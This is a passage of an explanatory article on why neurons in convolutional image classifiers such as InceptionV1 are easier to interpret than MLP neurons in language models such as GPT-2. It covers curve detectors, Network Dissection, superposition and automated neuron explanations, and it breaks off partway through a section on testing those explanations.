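# Why neurons in convolutional image networks are easier to interpret than neurons in language model MLPs

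## What is being compared, and what makes a neuron interpretable?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low or zero for others. One branch of interpretability research tries to work out what the inputs that produce high activations have in common. Much of the early work studied convolutional networks that classify images, and found neurons that activate strongly for curves at a given angle or for dog heads. When researchers studied language models in the same way, they found far fewer neurons with such clear meanings.

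In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. They note that some real neurons come close to this, and ask why some models and tasks produce many such clean neurons while these are "vanishingly rare in others", by which they chiefly meant large language models.

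### One neuron in each kind of network

A convolutional layer receives a stack of maps, each of which records how strongly one neuron of the previous layer fired at each position in the image. To compute a new neuron, the network lays a small grid of weights over the same patch of every incoming map, multiplies, adds up the products together with a constant, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. Then it shifts the grid and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. In symbols, neuron k at position p has the activation

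a_k(p) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_j Σ_d w_kj(d) · a_j(p + d) )

where j runs over the incoming maps, d runs over the offsets within the patch (25 of them for a 5×5 filter), and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The weights have a direct reading, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained in *Zoom In*: a positive weight at some offset means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires there, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. "Neuron" here means the whole channel, one filter applied at every position, so a single neuron yields a map of activations for each image.

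The standard example of an interpretable neuron is neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier that interpretability researchers often study. Cammarata and colleagues examined this neuron at length in *Curve Detectors*. It fires on curves of one orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and fires less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Other neurons in the same layer respond to curves at the other angles. Neuron 379 was active in about 11% of cases across their dataset, usually weakly.

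Language models of the transformer type read text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold one vector for each token. This running vector, the residual stream, passes up through the model, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token's vector x separately, by widening it into a hidden layer h and then projecting it back:

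h = f( W_in x + b ), and the layer adds W_out h to x

That is the plain form used in GPT-2; some newer models add a multiplicative gate. A neuron is one coordinate of h. It has one activation per token, and the same weights apply to every token. Language models have a great many of these neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Those layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 86,016 in total.

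Three neurons described in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) are a language model counterpart to the curve detector. They are in the early layers and fire on the token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None of them fires on the English verb. This example makes language model neurons look somewhat easier to interpret than they usually are, because the model used SoLU, an activation function the researchers had designed to make neurons more interpretable. In ordinary models, they had made almost no progress with early MLP layers despite considerable effort.

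### Features, and why neurons might line up with them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge, a snout, or the word "die" in German. The term is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counted any function of the input as a feature, but they objected that this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second included only properties that people understand, which seemed too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

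A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Both kinds of network contain polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

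A list of seemingly unrelated triggers is evidence that a neuron is polysemantic, but it does not prove it, because people can wrongly judge the triggers to be unrelated. Some InceptionV1 neurons puzzled Olah's team until somebody noticed that they respond to fine texture on one side of the patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from generalisation across patterns that are in fact related.

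The leading hypothesis about why neurons become polysemantic is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. If feature A lies along one neuron and feature B along the other, feature C has to lie between them, say at (0.7, 0.7), so each neuron fires for two features. The overlap is large here because there are only two dimensions. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer has room for many extra features with little overlap.

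An active feature interferes with others by producing a faint false signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. How much this matters depends on feature density, the share of positions (or tokens) at which a feature is present. Sparse features, those with low density, seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. InceptionV1 seems to contain a real example of such features sharing neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a fairly late layer that detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car neuron, difficulty telling cars from dogs is unlikely to explain the mixing. Later layers can still separate the two as long as they rarely appear in the same picture.

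Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, if two features lie along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), each neuron's activation depends on both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. So we first have to ask why we should expect features to line up with neurons.

The usual explanation for why individual neurons can be interpretable is that some layers have a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we multiply its vectors by any invertible matrix M and fold M⁻¹ into the weights that read from it, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and there is no particular reason to expect any single one to be meaningful.

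An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore changes what the layer computes. This encourages features to align with the axes during training, but does not guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind, which include both channels in a convolutional network and hidden coordinates in an MLP layer. The comparison between the two is therefore fair, and the presence of an activation function alone cannot explain why one is easier to interpret than the other.

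### Three claims behind one word

A researcher who calls a neuron interpretable may mean any of three things, each supported by different evidence: that the inputs that activate it most strongly share a theme, that a description predicts its activity across the whole range, or that its role in the network matches the description.

Shared themes are the easiest to check. The researcher looks for what a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, have in common. In *Softmax Linear Units*, evaluators typically spent one or two minutes on about 20 snippets of text per neuron, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. Elhage and colleagues noted that evaluators saw few cases where the pattern was present but the neuron did not fire, so a neuron that fires on only some music phrases could pass as a detector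 of music. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because it shows only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly.

A stricter requirement is that an interpretation predict a neuron's activations over their whole range. To test the curve detector, Cammarata drew more than 800 images evenly from activation bands ranging from strong inhibition to strong firing, then sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Images with the strongest activations showed clean curves, while those with weaker activations showed curves that were too flat or slightly off angle, as expected of a curve detector. A second, unrelated trigger at low activations would have been evidence against that interpretation.

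Elhage and colleagues noted that many language model neurons look interpretable at their highest activations but, on further inspection, respond to other patterns at lower ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) describes a more orderly case, in which different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different levels, with little overlap. If that holds widely, a single description per neuron is the wrong goal, and a separate description for each range of activation might work better.

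Researchers commonly use two measures of how well a description predicts a neuron's activity. An explanation score measures how closely activations predicted from a written explanation match the real ones, usually as a correlation. Only a small share of GPT-2's neurons score well. For image networks, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true. Neither measures how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

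Testing a neuron's role requires looking at its downstream effects. This is easy in a single-layer language model, because each neuron affects the output directly through its weights. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that fires on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raise the probability of more such strings and lower that of common English words. For image networks, the most complete test is a reconstruction. *Curve Circuits* (2021) presents a small network with hand-crafted weights, based on the algorithm researchers had found in InceptionV1. Its artificial curve neurons respond to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's do.

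In larger language models, researchers usually test what a neuron does by removing it. Shilov and colleagues isolated six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they kept those six, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed every other neuron in the same MLP layers, the median was 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six does almost no damage, because the others carry the same signal, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

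Much of the recent work that rates language neurons more highly relies on evidence about their role in the model's computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. They also found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are learned sparse substitutes for an MLP layer, and concludes that neurons are a stronger basis for interpretation than researchers commonly assume. Both results are compatible with low explanation scores, because a neuron can matter to one computation and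 still fire in many unrelated settings.

### The candidate explanations

Image classifiers and language models differ in both data and architecture, and either difference could affect how interpretable their neurons are. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a toy model, polysemanticity is more common when the inputs are sparser, and more common in some architectures than in others. One way to separate the effects of data and architecture is to study vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches and have MLP layers like those of a language model.

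Part of the gap may come from measurement, because researchers have labelled image neurons and language neurons with different tools and held them to different standards. Feature density may also matter, since edges and curves appear throughout natural images, whereas a given word sense or name may be absent from nearly every token, and sparse features are easier to store in superposition. Weight sharing might help image neurons, because a filter reused at every position has to detect something useful everywhere. The spatial structure of images might also help, because a filter that covers a small patch can combine only what is close together. The activation function might contribute too, since InceptionV1's ReLU sets weak signals to exactly zero and the smoother functions common in language models do not. The transformer's dense connections may be another cause, because every MLP neuron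 reads from and writes to the whole residual stream, while a convolutional neuron in InceptionV1 takes its input directly from the neurons in the previous layer.

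## How many neurons in image networks have a clear meaning?

Estimates range from ten neurons in a whole network to about four in five of those in its early layers, depending on how much evidence a researcher requires. The ten are the curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1, the most thoroughly tested neurons in any image network discussed here. The higher figure comes from a catalogue of that network's first five layers, in which many of the neurons were studied for only a few minutes. Network Dissection, an automatic method that compares each neuron's activity with labelled images, gives figures between these two.

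### What the tests on curve detectors rule out

The curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Such a neuron could really be detecting something that often accompanies curves, or it could have an unnoticed second function. Cammarata and colleagues therefore divided the claim that these neurons detect curves into four: that curves themselves cause the firing, that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

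Top-activating examples do little to establish the first claim. Many of the images that most strongly activate neuron 379 show clocks, so someone who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. Feature visualisation helps to settle the question by starting with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. For the curve neurons, this always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. If a neuron had responded about equally to two kinds of thing, those varied images should have shown both.

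The researchers also used attribution, which traces an activation back to its inputs. Multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight gives its exact contribution to the neuron's total before the ReLU. When they did this for real photographs, they found that the curves in the images were responsible for the neuron's firing.

Feature visualisation cannot reveal a second function that appears only at low activations. Cammarata's hand-sorting test on neuron 379 also covered those levels, and he put many images that activated the neuron under "unrelated". Attribution revealed faint curves in many of these. He had found such curves hard to judge, partly because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages.

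However, strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and did not publish a figure for the share of curves that the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, which is the activation multiplied by how often it occurs. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The claim that the neuron has no second function therefore depends on how much of the other 45% comes from faint curves that the labeller missed.

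Photographs are not labelled with the radius or angle of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves. Some of these simple drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and fill made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons detect curves in general. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

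The researchers also used drawn angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape containing an edge at the right slope. An angle activated a neuron when one of its arms lined up with the preferred curve, and did so most strongly when the whole angle most resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. A curve detector should respond weakly to straight edges, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

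To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of them. That neuron's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next neuron's rose, as expected if both detect rotated versions of the same thing. The preferred orientations in 3b are spaced slightly unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve detectors", neurons that respond to curves at two orientations, help to fill these gaps.

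All of these tests compare a neuron's inputs with its output. The weights provide separate evidence, because they show how the network computes the response. Most of the input to a 3b curve detector comes from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from an early curve detector of similar orientation form a curve of positive values across the 5×5 grid, so the later neuron is excited by a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative at the same points. For a 3b detector at another angle, the pattern is rotated. If a curve detector also responded to something else, it would need other large weights, and the researchers saw no sign of any, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

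The hand-built replacement partly addresses the worry about those smaller weights. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. These detectors closely matched the originals on drawn curves, which shows that the algorithm the researchers had read from the weights is enough for basic curve detection. They handle varied colours and textures less well than the originals.

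None of this rules out a rare second trigger, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. The work also took longer than planned. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Yet they reported that they had understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, and that the months of testing mostly added detail. If that is typical, quick inspection is more informative than it seems, which matters because the catalogue of the early layers relies heavily on it.

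### A catalogue of the first five layers

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families of similar features. For each neuron, it draws on feature visualisations, dataset examples, the weights from the previous layer and how the next layer uses the neuron.

| Layer | Neurons | What many of them respond to |
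|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at various angles and contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position or of which side is darker; colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, textures, corners and very small curves |
| 3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, textures and the absence of colour |
| 3b | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals, parting fur, eyes and crude heads |

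In the first layer, 85% of the neurons fall into two families, edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 detect lines. Deeper layers have more families, and these are smaller. In 3a, for example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen of the texture-contrast neurons that at first puzzled Olah's team, or about 6% of the layer.

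In these layers, researchers can often check a neuron's label against its weights. One neuron in 3a appears to detect black-and-white images. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it fires when none of those detectors does, as the label would lead us to expect. The edge detectors in conv2d1 take their input from pairs of conv2d0 neurons that detect the same edge with dark and light reversed, so they respond to the edge whichever side is darker.

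Layer 3b was the hardest to interpret. Many of its neurons do not match any simple shape or texture but are not yet specific to an object either. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Olah estimated that the team could explain about 80% of the neurons across the five layers, which would be roughly 850 neurons, with about 200 left unexplained.

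The 80% is best taken as the share of early neurons for which experienced researchers had found a plausible description, often one consistent with the weights. The 850 neurons were not all tested as the curve detectors were, and the attention each received ranged from a whole article to a few minutes. The researchers who compiled the catalogue described its families as ad hoc. They suspected that some are "real", while others are categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence.

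The same researchers compared their own labels for neurons in layer 3b with the automatic labels from Network Dissection. Neurons they thought detected curves, boundaries or eyes were often labeled with an object they matched only weakly, even where such an early layer was unlikely to detect that object. The best automatic match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the researchers thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

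### Counting detectors automatically

Network Dissection, developed at MIT, replaces the researcher's judgement with a fixed procedure. It requires a large set of images in which people have marked where each concept appears, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network, record the neuron's activations at all positions, and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% exceed.
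2. Enlarge the neuron's activation map for each image to the size of the image, and mark the area where it is above the threshold.
3. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the marked area and the area labelled with the concept, counting all the images together.
4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is at least 0.04.

If M_k(x) is the area marked for neuron k in image x, and L_c(x) the area labelled with concept c, then

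IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Suppose a neuron's marked area totals 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 3,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/3,800, or about 0.05. The neuron passes the cut-off even though 80% of its marked area lies outside the concept. The cut-off is lenient, and "detector" here means something much weaker than it does for the curve neurons.

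MIT CSAIL has counted the neurons that detect a specific concept in networks with the layout of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. In the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it lists 13 of 96 neurons (14%) as detectors. These cover seven concepts, nearly all colours and textures. In third layers, one analysis found 101 detectors among 384 neurons (26%) and another found 110 (29%). In the fifth layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, 99 of 256 neurons (39%) were detectors. These cover 61 concepts, including pool tables, cockpits, crosswalks and heads.

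The figure for the first layer is low largely because of the list of concepts, even though this layer is the best understood part of an image network. People have labelled striped and veined textures, but not edges at a particular angle, so a neuron that detects such edges perfectly can go uncounted. The count includes only neurons that match a concept on the list, so it misses neurons with clear meanings that the list lacks.

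### Rotating the neurons

Network Dissection can also test whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. The experimenter applies a random rotation Q to the layer's activations a and treats each coordinate of the result, r = Qa, as if it were a neuron. Each of these coordinates is a mixture of the original neurons.

As with a change of coordinates in the residual stream, the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's accuracy stays the same. If clear meanings were spread evenly through the space, the rotated coordinates should match as many concepts as the original neurons do.

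Fewer coordinates match a concept after a layer is rotated. In a rotated fourth layer, MIT CSAIL found 49 detectors among 384 coordinates, or 13%, covering 17 concepts. Many of these detectors responded to textures such as grids and perforations and barely reached the cut-off. The shares in the unrotated third and fifth layers were two to three times as high, but this gives only a rough idea of the loss because the comparison is between different layers and, in some cases, different networks.

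Rotation has less effect in the first layer. The unrotated ImageNet network had 13 detectors among the layer's 96 neurons. A small rotation left 10 in one MIT CSAIL test, and a larger rotation left 8 in another. One possible reason is that a mixture of two colour detectors often still responds to a colour, whereas a mixture of a dog detector and a wheel detector no longer matches either concept well.

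The experiment supports the idea that training has aligned features with neurons in these networks, since the network's accuracy didn't depend on that alignment. In that fourth layer, about one arbitrary direction in eight passes the test, so some of the neurons that pass in ordinary layers would probably do so even if no feature were aligned with them. The 39% figure therefore probably overstates the share of neurons that training has given a meaning of their own.

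### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron mentioned earlier that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which also contains the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues considered whether it responds to something cats and cars have in common. Feature visualisation gave evidence against this, because it produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

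Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, become more common in deeper layers. The layer-by-layer appendix on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) in *Feature Visualization* first mentions them in layer 4d and describes many neurons in 4e this way. One proposed explanation is that later features are sparser and can share neurons with less interference, though researchers may also find it harder to recognise a shared theme in later layers. The appendix's observations are based on inspection and give no percentage. In his 2020 talk, Olah still listed the extent of polysemanticity as an open question.

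Some neurons only look polysemantic, as the texture-contrast neurons did at first. Neuron 406 in layer 4a seemed to detect curves facing upwards, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. When Cammarata and colleagues looked at the photographs that activated it, they found the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. All of the neuron's responses make sense if it detects a circle tilted in three dimensions. Mistakes like this inflate the count of neurons with several meanings.

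Researchers can also undercount features, either by giving a mixed neuron a single label or by missing features altogether. In the same talk, Olah asked whether some features go unseen because each is only ever a small part of many neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which can find directions that do not match any single neuron. In the early layers, Gorton found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the known ones. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

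A carefully made catalogue of neurons had missed features that the layer represents, even though the gaps were in the best-studied family in one of the best-studied parts of the network. Because orientation is continuous, a sparse autoencoder with plenty of directions could also divide the same family more finely without finding anything new, but that would explain extra detectors between closely spaced neighbours better than it explains detectors in the gaps. Either way, the original curve neurons are no less interpretable. Gorton's result shows that a layer can have many clear neurons and still hold some features in superposition.

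*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later applied the same tool to the middle of the network, and reports that superposition seems prevalent from layer 4a to 4e. It also notes that many of an autoencoder's directions may never activate. In one case it cites, only 12 million of 34 million did. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features are missed when neurons are studied individually.

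Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, offer a way to separate a neuron's meanings without training a second network. They collect the positions where a neuron fires most strongly and calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. If w holds the neuron's incoming weights and q the previous layer's activations, the contributions are

c = w ⊙ q

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A neuron that fires for dogs, violins and oceans should receive its input from different earlier neurons in each case, so its contributions should fall into three groups. An algorithm finds the groups, and the method then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. It divides the incoming weights so that the subunits always add up to the original signal, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

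Bağcı and colleagues report subunits with clearer meanings in several image models, including the recent vision model DINOv2, so mixed neurons are not unique to InceptionV1. The method could also make counting depend less on human judgement, but it has two limits. It uses only the strongest activations, so it would miss a second meaning that appears at low activations. A neuron can also have separate sets of inputs but only one meaning. The conv2d1 edge detectors take input from one set of neurons when the left side is darker and from another when the right side is, yet most people would say they detect a single feature.

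### How large a share the evidence supports

A defensible estimate is that about 80% of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers have a clear meaning, if that is one experienced researchers can describe after looking at examples, visualisations and weights. The share is much lower in the rest of the network. Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". If about 850 of those 3,000 are in the first five layers, the team understood about 2,150 of the roughly 9,000 neurons in later layers, or 24%.

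The true share of neurons with a clear meaning could be higher or lower than that 24%. The team had analysed thousands of neurons but not all of them, so some of the rest may have clear meanings that nobody had looked for. The share could also be lower, because researchers might say they understand a neuron quite well when they know it responds to both cats and cars, even though such a neuron does not have one clear meaning.

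Network Dissection's figures show the opposite trend with depth, rising from 14% in a first layer to 39% in a fifth. The networks differ, but the criterion probably matters more. Human inspectors can easily describe edges and textures but have trouble with the mixed neurons of later layers. The automatic method has no label for many early features, and does better once neurons respond to the objects and parts on its list. It also requires only one sufficiently good match per neuron, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars can pass as a detector of either.

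The strictest of the three standards set out earlier requires a description to hold over the whole range of activations, and there is little evidence on how many neurons meet it. Cammarata sorted images by hand only for neuron 379, because the work was so laborious. The evidence that the other curve detectors have a single meaning at low activations comes from their weights and their similarity to neuron 379. For most of the catalogue, the claim of a single meaning depends on the assumption that a neuron responds to the same thing whether it fires weakly or strongly.

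## How many neurons in language model MLPs have a clear meaning?

When people spend a minute or two looking at the text that most strongly activates a neuron in an ordinary language model, they find a common theme for about a third of neurons. Far fewer neurons have a short description that predicts their activity well. GPT-4 wrote one for fewer than 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Descriptions from newer methods score much higher on a newer model, although some of that improvement comes from a change in how researchers calculate the score.

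### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons, far too many for people to inspect. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to describe each neuron and to test the description. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the method, which has three steps:

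1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and pick out the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly. Show these to GPT-4, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, which has not seen the activations, and ask it to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token of some text.
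3. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

In the second step GPT-4 predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. The method uses the probabilities that GPT-4 assigns to all eleven numbers, and takes their weighted average as the simulated activation:

s_t = Σ_k k · P_t(k)

If GPT-4 is torn equally between 6 and 8, for example, the simulated activation is 7. The explanation score is then the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations a over all the tokens:

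score = Σ_t (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² · Σ_t (a_t − ā)² )

where s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance that the explanation accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any firings to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts where the neuron fires strongly, which were higher than scores on random text alone. Where the source specifies the text used, the figures below are scores on this kind of mix.

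Correlation was a cheap substitute for a more direct test. In that test, the experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how far its predictions of the next token move. The experimenter then does the same with the neuron's average activation, which contains no information about the text. If D_sim and D_mean are the average shifts in the two cases, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), then

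ablation score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean

A perfect explanation would leave the predictions unchanged and score 1, while one that did no better than the average would score 0. This test took too much compute to run on every neuron, but Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation agreed with it reasonably well. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case the explanations contained information that GPT-4 could use but a human reader would not understand.

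The scores were low, averaging 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.71) for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. A later audit found about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, with a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones.

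Scores were also lower for neurons closer to the output. They dropped sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models, and OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

### Is the neuron or the explainer at fault?

A neuron can score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good description. All three probably contributed. People were better than GPT-4 both at writing explanations and at predicting activations from them. Scores rose when Bills and colleagues used a more capable model to write the explanations, or had GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The 0.6% is therefore a lower bound on the share of neurons that a short description could capture this well.

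However, a second experiment by the same team suggests that better explainers would not be enough. The team searched layer 10's activation space for directions that GPT-4 could explain, whether or not they lined up with neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to bring its real activations closer to the simulated ones. They repeated this several times, with a new explanation each time. The final directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of all the neurons in the study.

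Both cases used the same explainer and simulator, so these models could describe some directions in this layer well. It is less clear whether GPT-2 XL uses those directions. The procedure could adjust thousands of coordinates to raise the score, so it might find a direction that matches a short description even if later layers never use it. The rotation experiments on image networks compared neurons with random directions, which is a fairer test of whether training has aligned features with neurons. The search in layer 10 shows only that some directions are much easier to describe than the neurons.

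OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Such a neuron would be monosemantic and still score badly. A neuron can also score well without its function being understood, because the score depends only on which text makes it fire. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

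### What people see in a minute or two

Before GPT-4 was available, Elhage and colleagues had people rate neurons. They were testing SoLU, the activation function mentioned earlier, but their ordinary models also provide a baseline for language model neurons in general. At each of five model sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, they mixed 60 randomly chosen neurons from an ordinary model with 60 from a SoLU model. Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

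About 35% of the ordinary neurons passed the test, which required one rule to cover at least 80% of a neuron's strongest firings. SoLU raised this to about 60% in all but the largest model. With 60 neurons per model, chance could move each estimate by about 12 percentage points either way, but the five results for ordinary neurons were close together, with 33% passing even at 64 layers. The human ratings therefore show no sign of the steep decline with model size that Bills and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

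The results varied more by evaluator than by model size. One evaluator judged about 20% of the ordinary neurons to have a clear meaning, while the other two judged about 40% to have one. When they discussed this afterwards, it seemed that the first evaluator had a higher standard and in particular was less willing to ignore small activations. The overall figure of one in three is therefore best read as the share of neurons that look clear when they fire strongly.

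Further experiments on this weakness later led Elhage and colleagues to doubt their measure, and they now point readers to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In that paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues examined examples from the full range of activations in a one-layer model. Under this stricter test, neurons were much harder to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion using automatic explanations.

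The explanation score is stricter than the human test when a neuron fires on only some phrases about music. A simulator given the description "phrases about music" will predict that the neuron fires on every such phrase, so any excerpt containing one on which it does not fire will lower the score.

### Testing the most confident explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 randomly chosen neurons that score 0.8 or more, checking whether each one fires on everything that fits its explanation and on nothing else.

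To look for missed cases, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To look for extra cases, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the explanation. They then checked these test sets by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

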